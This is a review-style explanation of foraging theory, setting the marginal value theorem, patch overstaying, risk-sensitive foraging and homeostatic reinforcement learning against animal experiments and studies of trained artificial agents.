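The theorem applies to any activity with diminishing returns. A male yellow dung fly fertilises more of a female's eggs the longer he mates with her, but each extra minute adds less, and he has to find another female afterwards. Parker and Stuart calculated in 1976 that he should mate for about 40 minutes, and the flies averaged 36. Few results match the theorem's predictions this closely. When Cassini, Kacelnik and Segura tested armadillos and guinea pigs in 1990, both species responded to the conditions in the right direction but fed in each patch for longer than predicted.

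Many later experiments have found the same excess, which researchers call overstaying or overharvesting. In *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*, the experimenters simulated every combination of stays in two patches to find the one that yielded the most food. Rats of both sexes chose combinations that yielded a lot of food, but they stayed longer than was best. Their stays also depended on the travel time in the previous session, even though it no longer affected how long they should stay.

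*Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* reports overharvesting only in the humans, even though the experimenters had warned them that searching each display exhaustively would lower their score. The human participants' answers afterwards gave no sign that they had misunderstood the task. Because not all animals overstay, an explanation has to account for differences between species and tasks as well as for why overstaying is the more common error.

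### Discounting, uncertainty and planning

One explanation is that foragers discount future rewards. The next item in the current patch comes immediately, while those in the next patch come only after travel, so discounting makes staying look better than it is. With 9 minutes of travel and a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the best stay in the example rises from 6 minutes to about 8.5.

If discounting fully explained overstaying, an animal should be equally impatient in other tasks. Blanchard and Hayden reported in 2015 that monkeys were more patient when foraging than in a standard choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, but Kane and colleagues found similar biases in rats across the two kinds of task. A fixed discount factor also doesn't explain why overstaying would change as a forager gains experience.

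Harhen and Bornstein proposed that people discount future rewards more when they are unsure what kind of habitat they are in. In their game, participants dug for gems on a series of planets. The first dig on a planet produced about 100 gems, and each further dig produced on average 20% of the previous haul on poor planets, 50% on neutral ones and 80% on rich ones. Travel to a new planet took about 15 seconds. The new planet had an 80% chance of being the same type as the last, but nobody told the participants this or that there were different types.

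In their model, the forager groups the planets it has visited by how fast they ran out, and adds a new group when a planet fits none of the old ones. It then estimates which group the present planet belongs to. The more evenly the probabilities are spread over the groups, the more uncertain the forager is, and the more it marks down the value of leaving:

value of leaving = average gain per second × seconds per dig × γ

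γ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as uncertainty rises. If γ were fixed at 1, this would be the deduction for time that the marginal value theorem requires.

On average, the 116 participants in the analysis overstayed, but only on poor and neutral planets. They overstayed less in the last two of the five blocks than in the first two. On poor and neutral planets, they also overstayed more just after the type of planet changed, when they had most reason to be unsure. The uncertainty model was the best fit for 64% of participants, compared with 22% for a learned version of the theorem and 14% for temporal-difference learning.

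The model's overall fit is the weaker part of this evidence. Because γ cannot exceed 1, the model can only reduce the value of leaving, and two parameters fitted separately to each person set by how much, so it was likely to reproduce overstaying. The decline with practice and the rise after a change of planet are more convincing, because ordinary discounting at a constant rate predicts neither. However, the researchers excluded 36 of their 176 recruits for unusually long or short average stays, so the bias may be larger or smaller in people generally.

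A forager may also know where it could go next, whereas the theorem assumes that it finds its next patch at random. Hall-McMaster and Luyckx point to bison that return to meadows where they have fed well, and to chimpanzees that travel directly to particular fruit trees. They also describe habitats in which the theorem fails to give the best time to leave, such as those where patches refill more slowly than the animal can return to them, or where gains rise at first as the animal finds the richest part of a patch. In the second case, an animal that obeyed the theorem might leave before its gains rose. It would do better to compare the background rate with the gain it expects over the next several moments.

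In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments* (2026), Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool tested whether people use such knowledge. Participants spent half an hour collecting coins on three islands. Each harvest took 3 seconds and yielded on average 88% of the one before, while travel took 10 seconds. The islands' starting yields drifted independently, so participants could collect more coins by remembering how good each island had been. To leave, a participant chose between two boats, each of which went to its usual island 80% of the time and to the other one 20%.

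Participants' choices of boat showed how much they planned. Suppose a boat goes off course and lands someone on an excellent island. A person who only repeats rewarded actions will pick that boat again, while someone who plans will pick the other boat, which normally goes there. The 127 participants in the analysis did a mixture of both. They left an island sooner when the other two islands had recently been good and later when those islands had been poor, and this pattern was stronger in people who planned more when choosing boats. A second sample gave the same result.

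A person who ignores the other islands stays too long when those islands are good and leaves too early when they are poor, so poor planning alone cannot produce a general tendency to leave late. Zalabak and colleagues did not measure overstaying, and their result does not suggest that people overstay because they fail to plan. In their simulations, an agent that chose fairly consistently earned most when its leaving threshold gave about 30% of the weight to the other islands and about 70% to the overall average. Part of the benefit of considering the other islands comes from correcting the average, which includes the island the agent is about to leave and cannot return to immediately.

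Researchers have suggested further causes, including sunk costs, risk aversion and a tendency to underestimate the delay that follows each reward. Several of these could operate together. Harhen and Bornstein have the best-supported explanation for the changes in overstaying they observed, but their experiment involved people playing an unfamiliar game for half an hour, so it is weaker evidence about rats that still leave late after many sessions of practice.

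### Dopamine and the expected value of a patch

These experiments use the time at which a forager leaves to infer what it expects. Neuroscientists can also record and imitate the signals from which an animal may learn its expectations. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard has done both with mice. In an earlier task from the laboratory, described by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology (Harvard MCB), mice with their heads held still ran on a wheel through a virtual landscape, where patches delivered drops of water at a declining rate. Bukwich, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Competitive integration of time and reward explains value-sensitive foraging decisions* that models in which time and rewards have opposite effects on the decision to leave could account for when the mice left.

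In the preprint *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) had mice forage for water in rich and poor habitats, choosing whether to stay in a patch or leave it. The choices depended on the reward the mice had just received, the recent rewards in the patch, and what they had learned to expect. They stayed longer in patches in the rich habitat. Computational models of their choices showed a bias whose change over time had the same shape as a learned value function.

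Whether the longer stays contradict the marginal value theorem depends on what makes a habitat rich. If the patches are identical and the rich habitat only has shorter travel between them, the best stay there is shorter. If every reward in the rich habitat is larger by the same factor, the best stay is the same in both habitats. Longer stays would be correct if, for instance, rewards in the rich patches declined more slowly. The more distinctive finding is that the decision to leave depended on learned expectations as well as on the rewards in the patch.

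Kingsbury and colleagues also recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. It followed the temporal-difference prediction error, which is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and V is the predicted value of a state. The error is positive when events turn out better than predicted, and a learner can use it to correct V. The researchers then used optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified cells with light, to produce dopamine signals calibrated to resemble those of a real reward. These artificial signals reproduced the bias in the mice's decisions.

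The artificial signals changed the internal reward without supplying any water, and the mice's foraging decisions changed too. This result is stronger evidence than the recordings, which could reflect expectations that arose elsewhere in the brain.

Dopamine may also affect leaving in another way. Niv and colleagues proposed in 2007 that its slowly changing background level tracks the background rate of reward. If so, more dopamine should make an animal leave sooner, because staying would mean giving up more reward elsewhere. The proposal is compatible with the results in mice if brief bursts update the animal's estimate of what a patch is worth, while the slow level tracks the background rate. Raising dopamine in an experiment would then alter both the animal's estimate of the patch and its estimate of the background rate.

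### Trained agents in patches

The experimenter knows an artificial agent's reward and discount factor exactly and does not have to infer them from behaviour. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first test of recurrent deep reinforcement-learning agents on a complex patch task. These agents are neural networks with a memory of recent events, and they learn which movements to make from reward alone.

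The agents moved around a flat simulated world, 32 metres on each side, with two half-spheres as patches. An agent inside a patch received a reward at every step, starting at 1/30 and shrinking by about 1% per step. Entering one patch immediately restored the other. The surface of a patch darkened from white to black as its yield fell, so an agent could see its current rate of gain but had to learn how much reward it could get by spending its time elsewhere.

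Wispinski and colleagues trained twelve agents for 120 million steps each, three at each of four discount factors. The distance between patches varied from 5 to 12 metres across training episodes. They then tested the agents at 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres. For each extra metre between patches, the agents stayed almost 10 steps longer in a patch. Cowie had found the same response in great tits.

On average, the agents stayed 15.8 steps longer than the marginal value theorem's optimum. If anything, this figure understates the excess, because the researchers calculated the background rate from the reward each agent actually collected. An agent that overstays collects less than it could, and the lower background rate makes the theorem's optimal departure later. The agents with discount factors nearest to 1 came closest to the optimal stay. According to the fitted line, the excess was nearly 3 steps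 shorter for each 0.001 increase in the discount factor.

The researchers then calculated how long an agent that discounts future rewards should stay in a patch. At each point, they compared leaving at once with taking one more reward first, simulating 5,000 further steps of alternate feeding and travel in each case. By this standard, the agents overstayed by an average of only 0.9 steps (standard error 2.8), so discounting accounts for most of the original excess. With twelve agents, the average error could still be several steps either way, and the agents stayed slightly too long or too briefly at individual distances.

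Similar corrections bring the behaviour of people and monkeys in computerised tasks closer to the theorem's predictions. Wispinski and colleagues note, however, that people gathering mushrooms in the wild leave a patch at about the time the theorem predicts without discounting. If people discount in the laboratory but not in the woods, the laboratory task may explain their overstaying better than a fixed impatience does.

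The agents' internal activity also resembled recordings from foraging monkeys. Some units in the network became steadily more active during a visit, and their activity rose faster before early departures than before late ones. When the patches were further apart, the activity had to rise further before the agent left. In monkeys, greater distance also slows the rise. The resemblance suggests that training on reward can produce an accumulating signal, though Wispinski and colleagues caution that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily use it to decide when to leave.

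In December 2025 Fonseca and colleagues compared three standard learning algorithms on a two-dimensional version of the task, with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. One, DreamerV2, learns a world model, a network that predicts the agent's observations and rewards, and improves its policy on sequences of events that the model generates. The other two, PPO and R2D2, learn directly from experience without such a model.

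The optimal stay in this task, according to the theorem, ranges from about 24 steps at the shortest distance between patches to about 40 at the longest. DreamerV2's stays were close to optimal on all four maps, though usually slightly too long. PPO stayed far too long on every map, and longest on the map with the shortest optimal stay. R2D2 showed no sign of learning. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximisation alone, produces efficient patch leaving.

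Their experiment cannot establish that much. They did not tune any of the algorithms to the task, trained each one only three times, and compared algorithms that differ in many ways besides the world model. The agents of Wispinski and colleagues learned to leave at nearly the right time for their discount factors without a world model, but they trained for 120 million steps, compared with 1.5 million in the 2025 study. A more cautious reading is that a world model helps an agent learn the task from less experience.

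### How a discount factor changes the aim

The 2022 agents overstayed even though they had learned well and had received the reward that the designers intended. Their discount factor had given them a different problem to solve. The patch with 10 items shows how large the difference can be. Let V be the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch, and let γ be the discount factor per minute. A discounting agent does best by leaving when

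g′(t) = −ln(γ) × γ^τ × V

The right-hand side is the cost of delaying all later patches by a moment. As γ approaches 1, it approaches the background rate, and the formula becomes Charnov's. With 9 minutes of travel, the results are:

| Discount factor per minute | Stay that is best for the agent | Items gained per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None (average reward) | 6.0 min | 0.400 |
| 0.95 | 7.1 min | 0.397 |
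| 0.9 | 8.5 min | 0.388 |
| 0.8 | 13.7 min | 0.341 |

The internal reward is one unit per item in every row. If the designer wants as many items per minute as possible, the agent in the last row falls 15% short of the maximum. More training would not help, because the agent is already doing the best it can by its own measure.

The loss also depends on how long it takes to travel between patches. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 3% when travel takes 9 minutes. When travel takes 25 minutes, the same agent stays in each patch for about 26 minutes instead of 10 and loses 17%. A discount factor that looks harmless in a test with patches close together can therefore cause a much larger loss when they are far apart.

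Changing the length of a time step has a similar effect. An agent that decides once a minute with a discount factor of 0.95 stays for about 7 minutes. If it decides every half-minute with the same factor, it discounts by nearly 10% per minute and stays for almost 8.5 minutes. Designers can avoid this by setting the discount per minute and converting it to match the step length, or by using average reward, which Wispinski and colleagues suggest as a better model of foraging animals.

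Discounting can still help an agent whose model of its surroundings is inaccurate. Harhen and Bornstein cite theoretical work showing that such an agent can do better if it gives less weight to distant rewards, since its predictions about them are the least reliable. The agent may then collect the most items with a discount factor below 1, even though the designer does not care when the items arrive. To find the best factor, the designer has to compare agents by the number of items they collect, because their discounted returns are calculated with different factors and are not comparable.

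## Energy reserves, risk and rewards that depend on bodily state

The value of food to a small bird in winter depends on how much fat the bird already has, whereas in the prey and patch models every joule counts equally, whether the currency is net rate or efficiency. The bird does not feed at night, so it needs enough fat at dusk to last until morning. A grub that brings it up to that level saves its life, but the same grub barely improves the chance of survival for a bird with fat to spare.

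Long-run averages also leave out the chance of getting little food on a given day. Stephens imagines two ways of feeding that both yield an average of 10 J a minute, with standard deviations of 10 J and 1,000 J. An animal that maximised its average rate would have no preference between them. Real animals usually do have a preference when two options differ only in variability, and ecologists call this risk sensitivity. "Risk" here means variability in food, not danger from predators. A risk-averse animal prefers the steadier option, and a risk-prone one prefers the more variable option.

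### The chance of ending the day short

In 1981 Stephens published a model with a different currency, the probability of surviving the night. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015) set out its derivation in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*. The bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird dies if they are below the amount it needs, N. Its risk of a shortfall is

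P(shortfall) = Φ((N − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the bird needs 10 units and can choose between a steady option and a variable one with the same average:

| | Steady option (σ = 1) | Variable option (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both average 9 units | 84% risk of shortfall | 63% |
| Both average 11 units | 16% | 37% |

Greater variability always brings the risk of falling short closer to 50%, so it helps a bird that would otherwise probably fall short and harms one that would otherwise probably have enough. Under the resulting daily energy budget rule, a bird should be risk-prone if its expected reserves at dusk are below the requirement (a negative budget) and risk-averse if they are above it (a positive budget).

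A bird on a negative budget should even accept less food on average in return for more variability. An option that averages only 8 units with a standard deviation of 3 carries a 75% risk, compared with 84% for the steady option. A rate-maximising bird would reject the variable option because its average is lower.

The rule's predictions are strongest near the threshold. If both options average 11 units and the variable one has a standard deviation of 1, choosing the variable option lowers the bird's chance of survival by 16 percentage points. If both average 13, the difference is about 0.1 points. An animal far from the threshold can show no preference, or the wrong one, with little effect on its survival. Lim and colleagues therefore proposed a "gradual" budget rule, in which selection for either preference weakens as expected reserves move away from the requirement in either direction.

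### Juncos on a budget

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam reported the first direct test in 1980, using seven yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating birds. The birds chose between constant and variable numbers of seeds. Five did so on a positive energy budget and four on a negative one, including two that did both. The birds preferred the constant reward when their budget was positive and the variable one when it was negative.

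Caraco (1981) repeated the work with four birds of another species in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*. He kept the aviaries at 10°C with ten hours of light, conditions in which a junco needed 765 millet seeds to maintain its weight. After 90 minutes of free feeding, it still needed 602. He then put the bird on a positive energy budget by withholding food for one hour and then feeding it 120 seeds an hour, or on a negative one by withholding food for four hours and then feeding it 60 an hour. In each test, the bird made 24 forced visits to learn what the two feeding stations offered, then 25 free choices. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

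| Energy budget | Tests | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |

The switch is striking, but the 84 tests came from only four birds, three in each condition. Gambling also probably couldn't have helped them. A bird on the negative budget could expect about 270 more seeds before dark, 332 fewer than it needed. If it had always chosen the most variable option in that condition, none or eight seeds with equal probability, its total would have had a standard deviation of about 33 seeds, leaving it ten standard deviations short. The juncos may have been following a tendency that helps in the wild, where a good patch might stay good all afternoon, but their preference did not improve their chances in the aviary.

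The procedure also made the delays vary along with the amounts, a problem Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) describe in *Risky Theories*. The experimenters had made the wait after each reward proportional to its size, so that each bird's hourly intake stayed on its planned budget whichever station it chose. In 1990 Caraco and colleagues avoided the problem by using temperature to change how much energy yellow-eyed juncos needed. At 1°C the birds preferred a station that gave either one or seven seeds, and at 19°C they preferred one that always gave four. This is better evidence that energy needs affect preference, because the food and its timing were the same at both temperatures.

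### Later evidence and rival explanations

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species. When the amount of food varied, animals were mostly risk-averse and sometimes indifferent, and in some studies the preference depended on the energy budget. When the delay before food varied, they were always risk-prone. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports that when Kacelnik and El Mouden returned to the budget rule in 2013, they found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies that varied both the amount of food and the energy budget.

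Lim and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the negative results tend to come from larger species, which can survive a night without food more easily, and that some of the animals may have been too far from the threshold for their choice to matter. The second argument would account for almost any result unless the experimenter had measured how close each animal was to starving. It also does not explain why Caraco's juncos had such strong preferences when they were so far below their requirement.

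The order of an animal's choices provides a sharper test of the budget rule. A bird that gambles because it is short of food needs a win even more after a loss. Houston and Rosenström show that the budget rule, applied choice by choice, never predicts that an animal will abandon the variable option after a loss. Yet monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after a win and switch after a loss, though this pattern depends on the details of the task.

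Several explanations start from how animals perceive and learn. One uses Weber's law, by which the error in judging a quantity grows in proportion to the quantity. Suppose a bird chooses between a fixed four seeds and a variable option that gives one or seven with equal probability. It recalls one reward from each option and picks the larger. One seed nearly always seems fewer than four. Seven usually seems more, but the bird remembers larger amounts less precisely, so seven sometimes seems fewer than four. If the typical error is 30% of the amount, the bird picks the variable option about 45% of the time, which makes it mildly risk-averse. When the quantities are delays, the bird prefers the smaller one, so the same errors make it risk-prone.

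Kacelnik and Bateson consider Weber's law the only general explanation for the contrast between amounts and delays, but it doesn't explain why the energy budget should ever affect preference. Houston and Rosenström also list many experiments in which animals, including pigeons, rats, monkeys and apes, preferred variable amounts even though high and low rewards were equally likely. Shafir suggested in 2000 that the energy budget determines the direction of an animal's preference and Weber's law determines its strength, so the functional and mechanistic accounts could both be correct.

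The preference for variable delays may also come from averaging rates in the wrong way. Pigeons prefer a variable delay before water to a fixed delay of 15 seconds, even when both average the same. If the variable delay is 5 seconds on half the trials and 25 on the rest, one unit of water arrives at a rate of 0.2 or 0.04 units per second. These rates average 0.12, compared with 0.067 for the fixed delay. But over many trials, both options deliver water at the same rate. Kacelnik and Bateson attribute the error to associative learning, in which the delay between a choice and its reward has more influence than the delay before the next choice.

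Some behaviour that looks like risk sensitivity is simply rate maximising. A bee takes less than twice as long to drink twice as much nectar, so flowers with variable volumes can give a higher rate of intake than flowers with a constant volume and the same average. Caraco's paper also raises the possibility that a hungry animal might do better to use less energy than to gamble, but the juncos had no way to cut their energy use. Houston and Rosenström conclude that the field has no simple general account, mechanistic or evolutionary, that fits the evidence.

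### Working backwards from dusk

Stephens's bird chooses once and keeps to its choice all day, whereas a real bird can change its behaviour as its reserves change. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara, and separately Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, developed models for this case using dynamic programming, Bellman's method of working backwards from the last moment. Let F(x, t) be the best chance of surviving the night for a bird with reserves x at time t. At dusk F is 1 if the bird has enough and 0 if it has not. At any earlier time,

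F(x, t) = the highest value, over all feeding sites, of (1 − m) × average of F(x + g, t + 1)

Here m is the probability that a predator kills the bird at that site during the next period, and g is the net energy the bird gains there, which may vary by chance.

Suppose a bird needs 3 units at dusk. In a hedge it is safe from predators but has only a 50% chance of finding a unit of food in each period. In an open field it always finds one, but has a 10% chance of being killed. With one period left, a bird with 2 units has a 50% chance in the hedge and 90% in the field, so it should go to the field. With two periods left, the hedge gives it a 50% chance of reaching 3 units at once and otherwise leaves it in the position just described. Its chance of survival is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%, so it should stay in the hedge. The other entries follow in the same way:

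| Reserves | 3 periods left | 2 periods left | 1 period left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 100%, hedge | 100%, hedge | 100%, hedge |
| 2 | 98%, hedge | 95%, hedge | 90%, field |
| 1 | 88%, hedge | 81%, field | 0% |
| 0 | 73%, field | 0% | 0% |

In the table, with two periods left, one more unit of food raises the survival chance of a bird with 1 unit by 14 percentage points, from 81% to 95%. The gain is 5 points for a bird with 2 units and zero for a bird with 3. Birds with less food should therefore accept more danger. A bird with 2 units should enter the field in the first of these two periods only if the chance of being killed there is below 5%. A bird with 1 unit should enter if that chance is up to 50%, assuming the usual 10% in the last period. Here both food and predation are measured as changes in the probability of being alive tomorrow, whereas the prey model has no common unit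 for them.

The survival threshold is sharp only at dusk, when a bird just below its requirement will almost certainly die. Earlier in the day the bird may still make up the difference, so its chance of survival rises with its reserves along a smooth, S-shaped curve. Houston and Rosenström argue that the relevant curve is the smooth one that applies when the bird makes its decision. They were responding to Lim and colleagues, who had said that a standard economic measure of risk aversion is undefined in the energy budget model because the model's value curve is a step.

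Dynamic models also show why hunger alone does not make gambling worthwhile. A bird that must survive a series of winter days needs some reserves each morning as well as enough each night. With many days to go, each extra unit of reserves adds less to its chance of survival than the one before, so a steady option is better than a gamble with the same average.

Reproduction can add a second threshold. Houston and Rosenström give an example in which survival is worth 5 and survival with reproduction is worth 7. Suppose survival takes 10 units, survival with reproduction takes 12, and every option averages 11. A certain 11 is worth 5. An even chance of 10 or 12 is worth 6, because the animal survives either way and may reproduce. An even chance of 8 or 14 is worth only 3.5. The option with intermediate variability is best, and Hurly and Oseen found that rufous hummingbirds preferred such options.

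Such flexible models need independent measurements even more than the prey model does. Here, those measurements are of the thresholds, the number of days and the dangers. A bird could not easily use F as its internal reward, because it would have to know the probability of every gain and every attack. It would need a simpler signal from its own body.

### Reward as a reduction in need

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a study of salt appetite, points out that most theories of reinforcement learning do not explain how the reward value of a nutrient varies with the body's needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed an answer in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar.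 The animal's state is a list of these variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal value, or setpoint, h*. Its drive D is the distance from the ideal state:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control the shape of the drive. The homeostatic reward for an event is the reduction in drive that it produces:

reward = D(now) − D(next)

With n = m = 2, D is ordinary distance. If food is the only need, one unit of it gives a reward of 1 to any bird at least one unit short, however hungry the bird is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit. A bird 3 units short gets a reward of 9 − 4 = 5 from one unit of food, a bird 1 unit short gets 1, and a bird at its setpoint gets −1, because eating takes it past the ideal. If the bird that is 3 units short of food is also 4 units short of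 water, its reward for the same unit of food drops from 5 to about 1.9.

To find what an agent with this reward will learn, write D₀ for the starting distance and D₁, D₂, … for the later ones. The discounted return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later distance appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, in the next term, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

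G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so if γ is below 1, it maximises its reward by minimising the weighted sum of later distances, which means returning to the ideal state quickly and staying there. If γ equals 1, the intermediate distances cancel and G is the starting distance minus the final one.

Suppose an agent starts at a distance of 4. It could go straight to 0 and stay there for the next two steps, or it could move out to 8, stay there for a step and then return to 0. Without discounting, both paths give a total reward of 4, even if the second nearly kills the agent. With γ = 0.9, the first gives 4 and the second about 2.5.

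Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, but this depends on defining reward as a change in distance. An agent whose reward at every step was −D would prefer the direct path even without discounting, because its later distances add up to 0 on that path and 16 on the other. The result therefore shows that homeostatic reward requires discounting, but it is weaker evidence about why animals discount.

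The formula also assumes that the agent finishes at the setpoint or lives indefinitely. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the final distance from the setpoint counts 1/(1 − γ) times as much as it otherwise would, or ten times as much when γ is 0.9. An agent could then learn to neglect its needs for most of the episode and recover just before the end.

### What the theory explains about animals

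Keramati and Gutkin simulated several findings that had been difficult to explain with Hull's theory that animals act to reduce drives. In one experiment, rats received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learns the same response, since a small deviation from normal temperature before the injection prevents a larger one after it.

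Another experiment separated the taste of water from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Yet they stopped seeking water once they had received enough in total, whichever route it took. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates from taste how much a drink will reduce its need, and that this estimate determines the reward. In their model, the animal's actual state changes only with what it absorbs. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the animal overestimate the energy it contains.

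In the same account, internal reward can also make an animal overeat. Suppose a very palatable food adds a bonus T to the reward, whatever the animal's state. If drive is the square of the deficit and each portion supplies K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). With T = 2 and K = 1, the animal eats as if its ideal reserves were one unit higher than they are.

These simulations reproduce known results, using parameters the modellers chose. The theory also makes testable predictions, for example that a large portion can be less rewarding than a medium one if it takes the animal past its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that they cannot yet explain rewards such as novelty and company, which have no obvious setpoint. They also note that parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily stability for their young.

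Homeostatic reward and the energy budget rule predict different choices for a bird that is close to starving. Suppose a bird is 3 units short of the energy it needs to survive the night and has one choice left before dark. It can take 1 unit for certain or a one-in-three chance of 3 units. If its drive is the square of its shortfall, the certain unit earns a reward of 5 and the gamble an average of 3, so the bird takes the certain unit and dies. A bird that follows the budget rule gambles and survives one time in three. An agent with this kind of drive is risk-averse whenever it is below its setpoint, however large the shortfall. That fits the many animals that avoid variable amounts, but not the juncos at 1°C.

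A reward equal to the rise in F would correct this. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the final outcome minus the starting chance of survival. The total would depend only on these endpoints, which is an advantage here because the bird would gamble exactly when gambling raised its chance of living. But someone would have to calculate F first, and homeostatic reward is attractive mainly because it avoids that calculation.

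### Artificial agents with bodily needs

A designer can give an artificial agent internal variables that run down and reward it for restoring them. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines reward as a constant times the reduction in drive, for agents controlled by neural networks with a memory of earlier inputs. It treats each agent as having a vulnerable body and studies what happens when agents' internal states are coupled. In a simple case, an agent's drive might be the sum of its own squared deficit and its partner's. If the constant is 1, the agent is full and its partner is 3 units short, the agent gets a reward of −1 for eating a unit and 5 for giving it to its partner. The agent therefore has a reason to share without a separate reward for sharing.

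An agent that earned one point for every unit of food or water, like the one point per item in the patch tasks, would keep collecting whichever it could get faster and never stop. An agent rewarded for reducing a drive behaves differently. If it has deficits of 3 in both food and water, and its drive is the sum of their squares, the first unit of food earns 5, the second 3, the third 1 and the fourth −1. When both are equally easy to reach, the agent turns to water after its first unit of food, and it stops when it has enough of both.

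The agent is not safe while it learns. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint and moved one unit at a time. On average the agents reached the setpoint, and Keramati and Gutkin emphasise that none strayed beyond a limit, which was 61 units, about twice the starting distance. If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died. An agent that could move 40 units in a single action would have had much less opportunity to learn from small mistakes.

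*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) criticizes the original framework for treating homeostasis as an episode that ends, when for a living body it is a continuous goal. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach from short-term needs to eating over longer periods.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives conditions under which an algorithm can solve a version of the problem. The agent tracks its deviation from the setpoint and tries to minimize the expected value of the final deviation raised to a power q. If the task lasts for a fixed number of steps, the algorithm works for any q of at least 1. If the task continues indefinitely with discount factor γ, the algorithm is guaranteed to work only for q = 1, and only when the deviation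 also grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step. The guarantee for indefinite tasks therefore doesn't cover the squared deviation (q = 2) that makes food more rewarding to a hungrier agent.

A preferred range may also suit a machine better than a single setpoint. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a design proposal, gives each internal variable, such as available energy, heat, motor strain or the agent's own uncertainty, a preferred range with soft edges. Unlike an exact setpoint, a range of acceptable battery levels gives a robot no reason to return to its charger whenever the level drops slightly.

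A robot that only keeps its battery charged is of little use, so its designer has to add a reward for work. Suppose each sample the robot gathers uses one unit of charge, its ideal charge is 10 units, and its drive is the square of the deficit. If it judges one sample at a time, a robot with a bonus of 10 per sample stops gathering when 5 units are left. With a bonus of 20, it still gains by spending its last unit, because its drive increases by only 19. The designer has to choose a bonus small enough that the robot keeps the charge it needs for the journey back.

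## Simple rules and learned values under limited computation

Leaving a patch at the best moment also takes a lot of information, though it looks much easier than calculating the chance of surviving the night. To apply the marginal value theorem exactly, a bird must know how fast each kind of patch runs out, how common each kind is and how long journeys take. From these it must work out a background rate that depends on its own later decisions. If the habitat changes, it also needs to know how quickly. Ecologists have therefore looked for rules of thumb that an animal could follow with a sense of time, a rough count or a short memory.

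### Rules that need only a clock, a count or a short memory

The simplest rule is to stay in every patch for the same length of time. Another is to leave once a set period, called the giving-up time, has passed since the last find. Under a third rule, the forager's tendency to stay fades with time and rises or falls by a step at each find.

The best rule depends on how food is distributed among patches. Suppose patches hold five items on average and a bird searches each patch at random. If every patch holds exactly five, each find leaves one fewer, so it should make the bird more likely to leave. If half the patches are empty and half hold ten, the first find means that nine remain, so the bird should stay. If the number varies by pure chance around five (a Poisson distribution), a find gives no information about how many are left. The expected number left depends only on how long the bird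 has searched, so leaving after a fixed time is as good as any other rule.

A giving-up time suits the habitat of empty and full patches, because the bird abandons an empty patch quickly and each find in a full one restarts the clock. Its weakness is that an unlucky gap can drive the bird out of a rich patch. The right limit also depends on the background rate, so a bird in a changing habitat has to keep estimating what the habitat offers. It can do this with a running average:

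new estimate = w × latest experience + (1 − w) × old estimate

If w is 1, only the latest experience counts. A high w lets the bird follow real changes quickly but also makes it respond to random variation.

Suppose a bird finds 10t/(t + 4) items in t minutes in a patch, and its journeys between patches last either 1 minute or 25. If it treated its last journey as typical, it would stay for 2 minutes after a short journey and 10 after a long one. If it used the average journey of 13 minutes, it would always stay for 7.2 minutes. The table shows the items gained per minute under these two rules and a third halfway between them, in two habitats. In the first, each journey is short or long at random. In the second, short and long journeys come in spells lasting days, with equal time spent in each kind of spell.

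| Stay after a short or long journey | Random journeys | Long spells |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 or 7.2 min | 0.318 | 0.492 |
| 4.6 or 8.6 min | 0.311 | 0.579 |
| 2 or 10 min | 0.276 | 0.658 |

The bird does best to ignore its last journey when journeys are random, because that journey has no bearing on the next. When similar journeys come in long spells, the last one predicts the next one very well.

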